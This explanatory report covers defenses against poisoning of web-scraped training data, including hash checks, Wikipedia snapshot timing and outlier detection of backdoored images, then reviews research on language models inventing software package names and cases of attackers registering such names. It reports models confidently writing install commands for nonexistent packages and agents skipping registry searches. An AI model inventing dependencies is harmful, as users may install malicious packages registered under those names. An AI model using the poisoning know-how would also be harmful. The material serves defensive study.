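| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, OBELISC, RefinedWeb | None, although all three came out after the first version of the study |

Published hashes do nothing unless downloaders check files against them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub. Only one script per dataset could verify hashes, and only the one for FaceScrub did so by default.

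Most people use img2dataset for the larger lists, and the researchers added an option to it for verifying SHA-256 hashes. Verification is off by default in version 1.47.0, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page. The program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of each image, but compares it with the published hash only if the user specifies which column of the list holds the published hashes. The documentation offers the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that the check rejects some images that are still good.

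The program normally resizes images before storing them, so the stored files no longer match the published hashes. But the saved hashes come from the files as they arrived, so a developer could later compare them with the published list and drop the mismatches without downloading anything again. There seem to be no public figures on how many developers verify hashes, either during the download or afterwards. The program's default settings still matter for very large downloads, since Oh and colleagues used it for their 2026 crawl of DataComp links.

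Government advice is stricter than these defaults. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity centers of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises curators to attach a hash to every item and downloaders to discard any item that fails the hash check. The agencies do not discuss how much harmless data would be lost this way.

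They also want curators to download their own lists again periodically and remove or flag links whose content has changed. Removing a link breaks another of the four conditions, because new downloaders no longer use the stale reference, but it does not help anyone who has an older copy of the list.

### Telling harmless changes from harmful ones

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint based on what an image looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same fingerprint or a similar one. Accepting similar fingerprints would keep many of the images that a strict check discards. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its fingerprint is close enough to the original's to be accepted.

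Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. They base this on earlier work that fooled such hashes in other settings. They did not test whether images altered to fool the hashes would still poison a model, and they leave looser checks to future work.

Requiring a closer match limits what attackers can change but discards more harmless images. In their search of LAION-400M, for example, the researchers counted an image as changed if its similarity to the original was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Nine months after the dataset's release, that threshold would have excluded about 45% of the list.

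Instead of checking the image, the downloader can check whether the domain has changed owners. It looks up when the domain's current registration began and compares this with the date the curator indexed the link. If the registration is newer, the domain may have a new owner. Like a hash check, this stops users from accepting content without checking its origin, but it still accepts a photograph that the same owner has only recompressed. It also takes little work, because one lookup covers every image on a domain, and LAION-400M's 408 million links involve only 5.6 million domains.

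Carlini and colleagues got false alarms from two CC-3M domains whose registrations had lapsed only briefly, but a downloader could drop so few domains without much loss.

Missed attacks are a bigger problem. An attacker can buy a domain from its owner without the domain expiring, or break into a website without changing its registration. The check also needs the date on which the curator indexed each link. If a downloader used the dataset's release date instead, the check would miss domains that changed hands while the curator was still collecting links.

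A downloader could combine the two checks by keeping an image if its hash matches or if its domain's registration has not changed since indexing. Nobody appears to have measured how many of CC-3M's 1.8 million changed images this would save. The agencies do not mention registration dates in their advice on link lists.

### Storing copies

If a curator publishes the images instead of links to them, nobody needs to follow the links, and it no longer matters who owns the domains. Files on hosts built for long-term storage seem to stay the same. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) describes a collection of 37 public battery datasets, most of them from research repositories. The hosts had published checksums, which are short fingerprints like content hashes, for 5,935 of the files, and every one of them matched. In CC-3M, only 38% of the images still online matched.

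A checksum offers little protection if it comes from the same host as the file, because a dishonest host could change both. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs for training a detector of dog droppings, is also distributed through systems that derive a file's address from its content. Changing the file changes its address, so the reference itself acts as a hash check.

Carlini and colleagues call storing copies the simplest defense but consider it unrealistic for most large image lists because of cost, privacy and the law. Just downloading LAION-5B's images took a week on ten machines, according to PyPI.

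Money does not solve the other two problems, copyright and privacy. A curator who publishes copies of other people's images takes on the copyright risk that each downloader would bear if the curator published only links. Publishing links with hashes also protects privacy better than publishing copies, because later downloaders cannot fetch a photograph that has been removed from its original address.

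A developer can keep a private copy of the dataset and train on it repeatedly, so only the first download is exposed to changed links. For such copies, the NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed database that allows additions but no unrecorded edits. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version becomes a separate entry. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and stops if the check fails. These measures protect the data from later tampering, but they preserve anything harmful from the first download.

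### Delaying snapshots and comparing crawls

Wikipedia needs a different defense, because an attacker can time harmful edits to appear just before a snapshot without any domain changing owners. A hash of the snapshot would only confirm that everyone had received the same harmful text.

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes that would give volunteers time to find such edits. One is to copy the articles in random order instead of by article number. Volunteers took about two and a half hours on average to detect vandalism to the English edition. If the copying were random and spread over 24 hours, an attacker could not predict when an article would be copied. The researchers estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles, assuming the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

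The other defense is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Past edit records suggest that volunteers revert about 50% of harmful edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share left in the snapshot would fall from about half to a tenth. Corrections should come only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

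Both changes rely on someone noticing the edit, so attackers might choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. Snapshot timing is also easier to predict in many smaller editions. The researchers estimated that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one. Random ordering would remove the advantage of predictable timing but would not add moderators. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem before publishing, but in May 2025 the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended the same two changes.

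General web crawls have neither a trusted original nor moderators. Carlini and colleagues, like the agencies, suggest relying on agreement between websites, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but developers would lose material that appears in only one place. The agencies advise organizations that lack the resources to vet crawled data against using it until some infrastructure exists for establishing trust.

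Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. The comparison might also reveal a domain whose pages had all changed at once, but the researchers outline the idea without testing it.

### Looking for poison after download

Developers already filter web text for quality, but these filters do not target deliberate attacks. In the HalfLife study by Graf and colleagues, quality filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often than pages with their original comments, a difference too small to help detect attacks.

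Having a model rewrite the pages works better against some kinds of poison than others. In one test, Graf and colleagues planted harmful question-and-answer exchanges, each with a trigger phrase, in 300 documents. Rewriting left the trigger in only 6.7% of the documents but the harmful answer in 70%. It can therefore separate a trigger from the behavior it was meant to set off while leaving the harmful text in the training data.

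Detection has been more successful for models that match images with text. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the suspect data. The model represents each image as a point, with similar images close together. The researchers then drew random batches of images and measured how isolated each point was compared with its nearest neighbors in the batch.

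Poisoned images with the same trigger are close to one another and far from all other images. But if they make up 0.01% of the data, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one in that batch. It then stands out because its nearest neighbors are clean images that are far away.

Huang and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack on CC-3M. With one common type of image model, their best methods ranked a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. One of these attacks paired a single picture with many captions that already contained the target word, which closely resembled the experiment on LAION-400M. Detection was weaker with a second type of model, falling to about 71% for an attack that put a trigger only into images with suitable captions. A developer could use the first type to clean the data and then train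 any other model on what remains.

Removing the most suspicious 10% of images and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on the model's ordinary accuracy. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, this discards about 1,000 images for each poisoned one, compared with roughly 5,500 for the hash check on the same dataset. For the simplest trigger, removing 1% was enough, or about 100 images for each poisoned one. But outlier detection only estimates how likely an image is to be poisoned, so it can miss altered files that a hash check would always catch.

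The scan took 15 minutes on four data-center graphics chips. Training the model it depends on took about 100 chip-hours, and the developer then has to train again on the cleaned data. The method is also unproven on the largest lists, since CC-3M has less than a thousandth as many links as LAION-5B. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which introduces a detection method called CASCADE, still uses CC-3M for its main comparison.

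Outlier detection can also find problems that were in the dataset from the start. Huang and colleagues noticed 798 very similar pictures of a birthday cake in CC-3M, all with the same caption. They suspected that models had learned these pictures as an accidental backdoor. To test this, they derived a small pattern from their own model and added it to unrelated photographs, which the model then mislabeled 92% of the time. The same procedure worked 99% of the time on a publicly released model trained on Conceptual 12M. The cake pictures were probably in the original dataset, in which case a hash check would have accepted them all.

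The NSA and its partners recommend removing outliers before training, but describe filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but the later experiments by Souly and colleagues give reason to doubt that this works for language models.

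## How often models invent package names

Content hashes protect against changed files but not against invented package names. The risk from invented names depends on how often models produce them and how often they repeat the same ones, because an attacker has to register a name before someone tries to install it. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers count different things and word their requests differently.

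Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues published the first large study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!*, in June 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. The study seems to predate the word "slopsquatting". *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word, from "slop", a dismissive term for AI output, and "typosquatting", and Andrew Nesbitt with popularizing it on Mastodon. The security company Socket was using it by April 2025. Some later work, including *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), credits Spracklen and colleagues with the term instead.

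### Where the names come from

A language model writes an install command the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Unless the model uses a search tool, nothing checks the package name against a registry. Package names follow conventions, so a name can look very likely even if nobody has ever published a package under it.

In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that models often invent package names by joining familiar fragments into a description of what the user wants. This happened most with new or niche technology, where the training data contains few examples. Other invented names merge two real ones. In the Chinese-language news article *幽靈依賴* ("ghost dependencies"), 張 (2026) gives the example of react-codeshift, which blends the names of the JavaScript packages react-codemod and jscodeshift. A security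 researcher has since registered the name.

Models can also generate package names that are wrong but have the correct format. Packages for the programming language Go usually have web addresses as names, many of them on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested models on commands for installing Go packages and found that more than half of the GitHub addresses the models generated were false.

Some errors come from confusing two kinds of name. A Python package has a package name, used in the install command, and one or more import names, used in the program. These can differ. For example, programmers install the image-processing package Pillow but import it as PIL. If a model puts an import name in an install command, the installer fetches whatever package someone has registered under that name, if any.

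JavaScript has similar cases. The web framework Ember provides a module called @ember/service inside its main package, and models sometimes treat it as a separate package. Only the Ember organization can publish under that name, because npm reserves the scope, the part before the slash, for its owner.

A model can also suggest a real package that is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, the blogger Schipper (2026) describes how someone who asks for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may get a command to install tabula. That package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right one is tabula-py. Studies that count only names that don't exist leave out this kind of error.

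Spracklen and colleagues looked for patterns in 76,489 invented Python names:

- About 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Real packages for eight other languages and platforms accounted for less than 1% between them.
- Only 13.4% were within one or two characters of a real Python package, while 48.6% were at least six characters away, so most were not misspellings.
- Just 133 names, or 0.17%, had belonged to packages since deleted from PyPI.

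The researchers had expected deleted packages to be a significant source of invented names. Their result means that the names models invent hardly overlap with the abandoned names JFrog found open to takeover.

張's article also says that 38% of invented names merge two real ones. This figure probably comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who found that 37.9% of names differed from a real package's name by three to five characters. That difference does not show how a model formed a name, and there seems to be no reliable count of merged names.

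It is still unclear why models produce invented package names instead of real ones, but a lack of knowledge does not fully explain it. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time, even about names from their own output. Random choice does not fully explain it either. Models normally pick at random among several likely fragments of text, but limiting them to the likeliest fragments did not lower the rate of invented names. The invented name is therefore often the output the model rates as most likely.

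### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues gave each model about 19,200 programming tasks per language. Half were popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models wrote Python and 14 of them also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

Because import names and package names differ, the code alone does not reveal which packages it needs. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways:

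1. They read any install commands in the model's answer, which appeared in about 7% of the output.
2. They showed the model its own code and asked which packages it required.
3. They repeated the original task and asked which packages would help with it.

A name counted as invented if it was missing from the 10 January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% for Python and 4.00% for JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26% and 36%.

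The overall figure of 19.7% therefore mostly reflects open models from 2023 and early 2024, many of them small. An earlier, informal test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, four to six times what Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. The rate was also about 10% higher for questions about recent topics than for questions about older ones.

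To see whether names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, with few cases in between. An attacker who collects invented names could therefore keep only those that a model repeats reliably. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account by the same team for general readers, gives the share that always recurred as 45%, rounded up from 43%.

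The 43% may overstate the repetition ordinary users would see. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at 0.01 a model answers the same question almost identically each time. If the repeat test used the same settings, they caused some of the repetition. The test also reused the exact wording of each prompt, whereas two programmers with the same problem would describe it differently.

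### Mentions and generations in 2026

The most recent comparable measurement is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the 2024 prompts to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces every figure in earlier versions.

Churilov reports two rates, which answer different questions:

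- The mention-level rate is the number of invented package names divided by the number of all package names in the model's answers. It gives the chance that a particular name is false.
- The generation-level rate is the number of answers with at least one invented name divided by the number of all answers. It gives the chance that a particular request produces a false name.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Generations | Refusals |
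|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate by mentions but the lowest by generations, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov counts all such answers as refusals, including empty ones and the single word "none". Refusals contain no package names, so they don't affect the mention-level rate, but they still count as answers and so lower the generation-level rate.

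Excluding refusals makes the comparison fairer. GPT-5.4-mini then invented a package name in about 3.1% of its remaining answers, the middle rate among the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 2.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest rate per package mentioned but the second-highest per answer, at 3.4%, because it names more packages in each answer.

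Between one request in 30 and one in 47 produced an invented name. At either rate, invented names are uncommon for one user but frequent across all users. Spracklen and colleagues point out that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a fraction of a percent would amount to tens of thousands of invented packages.

### Whether models have improved

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The comparison uses GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% as the best earlier result, but that figure is for Python only, while the 2026 range of 3.63% to 5.02% covers both languages.

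The newer models invent package names less often in JavaScript but show no sign of progress in Python. For Python, the rates were 3.59% to 5.76% for OpenAI's three models in 2024 and are 4.38% to 5.95% for the five newer models. For JavaScript, the range fell from 4.00–8.65% to 1.67–2.93%. All three OpenAI models had higher rates in JavaScript than in Python in 2024, whereas all five newer models have higher rates in Python.

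Churilov suggests that models have more ways to get Python package names wrong because the names mix several styles and often differ from the import names. This was equally true in 2024, so it may explain why Python is hard but not why results improved only for JavaScript.

Part of the change could come from differences in method. Spracklen and colleagues asked models to list packages and got almost four names per code sample. Churilov took names only from the import statements and install commands in each answer, and got about 0.7 names per answer. A model asked to list helpful packages may well give names it would never use in a program. This difference could also explain much of the fall in distinct invented names, from 205,474 in 2024 to 2,282.

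The evidence that open models have caught up comes from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. It has 671 billion parameters, while most of the open models in the 2024 study had 34 billion or fewer. Churilov does not extend the conclusion to smaller open models, which could still invent package names about as often as the 2024 models did.

The rate also varied with the kind of prompt. Across the five models, it was 2% to 3% of mentions for questions from Stack Overflow and about 5% for tasks that a language model had written. The overall rate therefore depends partly on using equal numbers of each.

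### How corrections lowered the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates from 4.62% to 6.10%. The fourth version used the same model answers and changed only the method of deciding which names were false, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

The largest correction concerned import names, which the earlier versions had looked up as if they were package names. A correct program could therefore appear to contain an invented package. Spracklen and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2024 and asked the models for package names to avoid it. Churilov now discards a name that appears only in import statements if a published table links it to an existing package. He still treats a name that appears even once in an install command as a possible invention, because the installer would fetch whatever package has that exact name.

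The second problem was that the earlier versions used package lists from 2025, so they counted a package as invented if someone had published it between the date of the list and the April 2026 test. Checking the live registries in November 2026 avoids this error but can miss invented names, because someone may have published packages under those names since April. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A name counted as missing only if two different lookups failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

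For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and one was a spelling variant of a real package. Churilov could not determine the status of the other 11.

Correct but obscure imports still count as inventions, because the table of import names covers only about 1,157 of the most common ones. Inventions can also go uncounted, because the software that extracts names recognizes only the most common install commands and misses names in other formats.

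Modules that come with a programming language can also cause false alarms. Python's os and json modules, for example, need no installation and have no entry on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models and found that counting such modules as invented packages raised the measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for the same error and found no cases.

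This raises some doubt about the 2024 baseline. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because attackers might already have registered some invented names, making them look real. But a small model that has to list the packages its code needs could easily include built-in modules, which would raise the rate. Djire and colleagues did not recalculate the 2024 results, so the size of any error in them is unknown.

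Many articles still give the older figures. 張's article, published a month before Churilov's fourth version, gives 4.62% to 6.10%. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026), a company newsletter from August, presents the 2024 average of 19.7% as if it described current models. For large models answering ordinary programming questions without search, the best available estimate is that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions are invented.

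### Names that several models share

A name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker than one that a single model invents. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, even though several of the models belonged to the same families and presumably had similar training data.

Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented, 88 of them for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Rates for single models do not show this concentration. If the registry allowed someone to register one of these names, that person could reach users of all five models.

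The corrections also changed this set. Earlier versions reported 127 shared names, a number the article by 張 repeats, but when Churilov recounted from the stored answers, the old method gave 139. The corrections removed 35 names, 26 of which had appeared only in correct import statements. All the models use common import names, so mistaking these for inventions inflates a list of shared names more than it inflates the overall rate.

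Just over half of the shared names, 54, differ by a single character from a registered package. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name and that all the model developers train on much the same pages. Models may also apply a naming convention where it does not hold, as the @ember/service module suggests. If either explanation is right, one developer's improvements to its own models would not stop other companies' models from inventing the same names.

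On average, two models shared about 22% of their combined invented names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared the most, at 34%. The overlap could reflect shared training data or similar naming habits, but the results do not show which.

### Prompts that elicit inventions

The rates above come from ordinary programming questions. Models invent packages much more often when the prompt itself contains a false name, as might happen if a user misremembers a package or copies a mistake from a web page. Djire and colleagues put invented names in their prompts and found that rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. With these prompts, the models invented between 81% and 95% of the Ruby packages they named.

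*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that could not be met, many of them for packages or features that do not exist. The right response was to point out the problem. The models responded correctly 86% of the time when a real package name contained a typo, but when the name was well formed but fictional, they wrote code for it 94% of the time.

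Larger models did only somewhat better with packages and other software features that do not exist. The failure rate fell from 88% among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 61% among those with at least 80 billion. For requests that were impossible in theory, such as an algorithm that would break a proven limit, it fell from 84% to 32%. Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at recognizing what is impossible but not what doesn't exist. A model can work out that two requirements contradict each other, but it can't determine by reasoning alone whether someone has published a package.

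Results for DeepSeek V3.2 show how much the prompt matters. In Churilov's test, 4.80% of the package names it gave were false. When Dasu and colleagues asked it for 22 JavaScript and Rust packages that do not exist, it complied every time. One answer included an install command, several usage examples and a security tip for a package nobody had published. Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question also raised the failure rate by 21 percentage points.

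Raj and Sahu studied small models that people can run on their own computers. In August 2026 they reported results from testing Llama 3.1 8B on 300 handwritten Python prompts, with a detector that flagged suspicious package names and made the model try again. Between 0% and 10% of prompts for routine work such as data engineering ended in failure, compared with 40% to 73% in several groups of prompts designed to make the model invent package names.

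These percentages are not comparable with Churilov's. They give the share of prompts for which the model still gave a flagged name after a second attempt, so they leave out errors that the retry fixed. The detector also flagged real packages if their registry entries looked suspicious. Of the 179 names it flagged in a slightly larger set of runs, half existed on PyPI, including tabula and pil. Some of those could be traps and others just obscure or outdated, but Raj and Sahu did not check every one. The study does show that the kind of prompt can matter more than the choice of model. This agrees with Dasu and colleagues' finding that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in their results and the model 15%.

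The two studies differ on how easily a false name misleads a model. Raj and Sahu gave Llama ten prompts that each named an invented package, and it used the exact name only once. It used real packages in six cases and a similar name, which the detector also flagged, in the other three. Ten prompts are too few to contradict the much larger study, and some of the invented names may have been easier to recognize as fakes.

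### Newer models and agents with search

Churilov's rates may be too low for new kinds of work. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so developers may have trained the newer models on them, and Churilov had no fresh prompts for comparison. The rates may also be too high for the best models. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, Haiku is the smaller of the two Claude models, and all five models tested are well behind the leading systems of December 2026. Nobody appears to have published how often those systems invent package names.

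None of the five models could search the web or a registry, but many programmers now work with agents that can. Park's report comes closest to testing directly how often such agents invent packages. Eleven models without agent tools each attempted 100 web development tasks. Most answers contained no invented packages, but some tasks that combined several new libraries produced two to four invented names each. Park then ran the ten tasks with the worst results by hand through three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models had. Cursor, which Park set up to consult current documentation and search results, invented even fewer.

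The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Tasks chosen because they went badly the first time tend to go better on a second try, even if nothing has changed. Several tasks also required the agent to use a library that did not exist, because the language model that wrote the tasks had made it up. These tasks were more a test of whether an agent would question its instructions than of whether it would invent a name unprompted.

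A search tool helps only if the agent uses it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested this with code repositories instead of packages. When the agent Cursor CLI searched before copying a repository, it got the right one 93.4% of the time. When it didn't search, it used an invented address 99.1% of the time. One Claude model searched readily and invented no addresses, while another avoided searching and invented them in 71.5% of cases. No equivalent study of packages seems to exist yet. It would need to run current agents on ordinary programming tasks and record how often they search and which names they try to install.

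## Which invented package names have been registered

People have registered some of the package names that models invent, but no public case yet shows that a model's recommendation led someone to install a harmful package. To show this, a case would need evidence that models invent the name, that the package was harmful, and that someone installed it on a model's advice. Every well-known case lacks evidence for at least one of these.

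| Case | Do models invent the name? | Was the package harmful? | Did a model cause installs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, a researcher's empty Python package (December 2023) | Yes | No | Plausible, not shown |
| react-codeshift, a researcher's empty JavaScript package (January 2026) | Almost certainly at least once | No | Probably, a few a day |
| One npm package in Churilov's study (2026) | Yes | Yes | Not studied |
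| PhantomRaven, about 330 npm packages including unused-imports (from August 2025) | Asserted, not shown | Secretly collected data, though the author denies malice | Asserted, not shown |
| The npm flood of August 2026, up to 993 packages | No | Yes | No evidence |

### Tests with empty packages

Lanyado (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, asked four models tens of thousands of programming questions and noticed huggingface-cli among the Python package names they invented. The models had confused the name of a real program, huggingface-cli, with the name of the package that contains it, huggingface_hub.

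Lanyado published an empty package under the invented name huggingface-cli in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). He also published a package under a nonsense name that nobody would install on purpose, to estimate how many downloads came from security scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered authentic. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, included a step to install huggingface-cli.

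The nonsense package helps to account for downloads by scanners that fetch every new package, but it does not explain why anyone else downloaded huggingface-cli. Someone who already knew the program could easily guess that the package had the same name. Readers of Alibaba's instructions would have installed it without asking a model, and nobody has shown that Alibaba's staff got the command from one. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 downloads by March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code, bad advice or user error caused them.

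The name react-codeshift, the blend of two real package names mentioned earlier, is easier to trace. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to a single change to a GitHub repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. At least two of the 47 included instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step.

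Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026. By then it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. Almost all were direct copies of the original repository, and a single user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, so the count measures how far one mistake spread rather than how often models make it.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. He attributes the first day's downloads to scanners and mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry. Unused packages normally get no downloads after that, so he concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills.

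This is a reasonable inference, since hardly anything except the skills mentioned the name. But npm's download counts do not identify who or what made a request. A person who pasted the command from a skill, or another researcher checking the name, would be counted the same way as an agent.

### Why download counts exaggerate

Download counts measure files sent, not people or computers. *npx Confusion* (Eriksen, 2026) puts automated traffic at 60 to 100 downloads for every new version of a package. Some companies' build servers also reinstall a project's packages each time the code changes, so one project can account for hundreds of downloads.

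A high download count also doesn't show that models were responsible. Eriksen registered 128 npm package names that nobody had published, although documentation or scripts included commands to run them. The packages were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026, and three of them accounted for 79% of the downloads. Most of the downloads seem to come from mistakes in documentation written by people. The most downloaded name, openapi-generator-cli, is a real package's name without the scope that identifies its owner. Models may repeat such mistakes, but the download figures don't show how many downloads they caused.

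### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

Koi Security's *PhantomRaven* (October 2025) described 126 npm packages that secretly collected information about the computers they were installed on. Each looked harmless on npm but listed a web address outside the registry among its requirements. The installer fetched the data-collecting code from that address, so the operator could change it at any time without publishing a new version.

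Koi Security counted more than 86,000 downloads, an average of about 680 per package. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) describes these as "more than 86,000 potential victims". At Eriksen's rate of 60 to 100 automated downloads per version, a package with seven to eleven versions could reach that average with no victims.

Articles on slopsquatting mention unused-imports more than any other PhantomRaven package. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. OSV's *MAL-2025-48781* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies unused-imports as malicious. Koi Security argues that a model might suggest the shorter name, and asserts that people installed PhantomRaven packages because of AI recommendations. But it shows no model output containing any of the names and traces no installation to a model.

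People could easily make the same mistake, because ESLint's traditional configuration files let programmers leave out the "eslint-plugin-" prefix. Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas's possible causes include AI recommendations, other packages that require it and outdated web pages. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but acknowledges that Aikido can't prove why attackers chose these names.

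It is unclear whether AI models invented the other PhantomRaven names. Sonatype found 83 more packages and says the campaign's names imitate organizations such as Adobe and Airbnb, or tools for AI agents. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found another 88, published between November 2025 and February 2026. Many had the names of real add-ons without their prefix or scope. Misal and Raj call this slopsquatting, but they also suggest that the operator was counting on developers to leave out the scope when typing a name, which would be a human error.

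Asking several models ordinary questions about cleaning up JavaScript code would show whether they suggest unused-imports. None of these accounts reports having done so.

How harmful the packages were is also disputed. Koi Security reported that they stole access tokens and other credentials. In March 2026, the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent, saying the data was meant to show organizations that they were vulnerable and to support reports to them, possibly for a reward. Misal and Raj found that no actual secrets or credentials appeared to have left the affected computers, and softened their article.

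They still had reasons to treat the packages as malware. The code collected far more than a test would need, nothing told users that they were part of an experiment, and the author kept changing account names. The author also published more packages after this exchange. Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* (2026) describes 33 of them, the latest from 26 April 2026. A comment in their code describes them as security tests.

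### The August 2026 npm flood

In early August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within days. Loading one into a program was enough to install malware. The campaign's AI label comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, which counted 788 packages. Despite its title, the report only suggests that the names were either AI slopsquatting or randomly generated typosquatting, and it gives no example of a model producing any of them.

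Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 packages and does not mention invented names. It describes an attacker who automated parts of the work, opening many accounts and joining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words in combinations that look random only to someone who does not know where the terms come from.

CloudSEK's *TXTBOOK*, which puts the total at 993, found that the names copy the private package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. "Bnpl" stands for "buy now, pay later", a service the group offers. The flood was therefore dependency confusion, the older attack on companies' private package names.

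Other evidence supports this explanation. OpenSourceMalware found the web addresses of Russian financial companies in the malware and suspected a link to an earlier campaign, Moika. SafeDep (2026) classifies Moika as dependency confusion and reports that it imitated a payment tool from another Russian bank, Sberbank. Microsoft (2026) describes packages from May whose names resemble those of companies' internal packages, including several of the same names.

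Calling the flood "AI slopsquatting" is therefore wrong and points defenders to the wrong fix. A company prevents dependency confusion by configuring its installers to fetch private packages only from its own registry. T-Bank would not have been protected if models had invented fewer names.

### How many invented names strangers register

Churilov appears to have made the only systematic count. His five models invented 2,282 distinct names in late April 2026, and he checked the registries again on 7 and 8 November. In those six months or so, somebody had registered 25 of the names, or 1.1%:

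- Twenty-two were published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect.
- One was an npm package that npm had removed because it contained malware.
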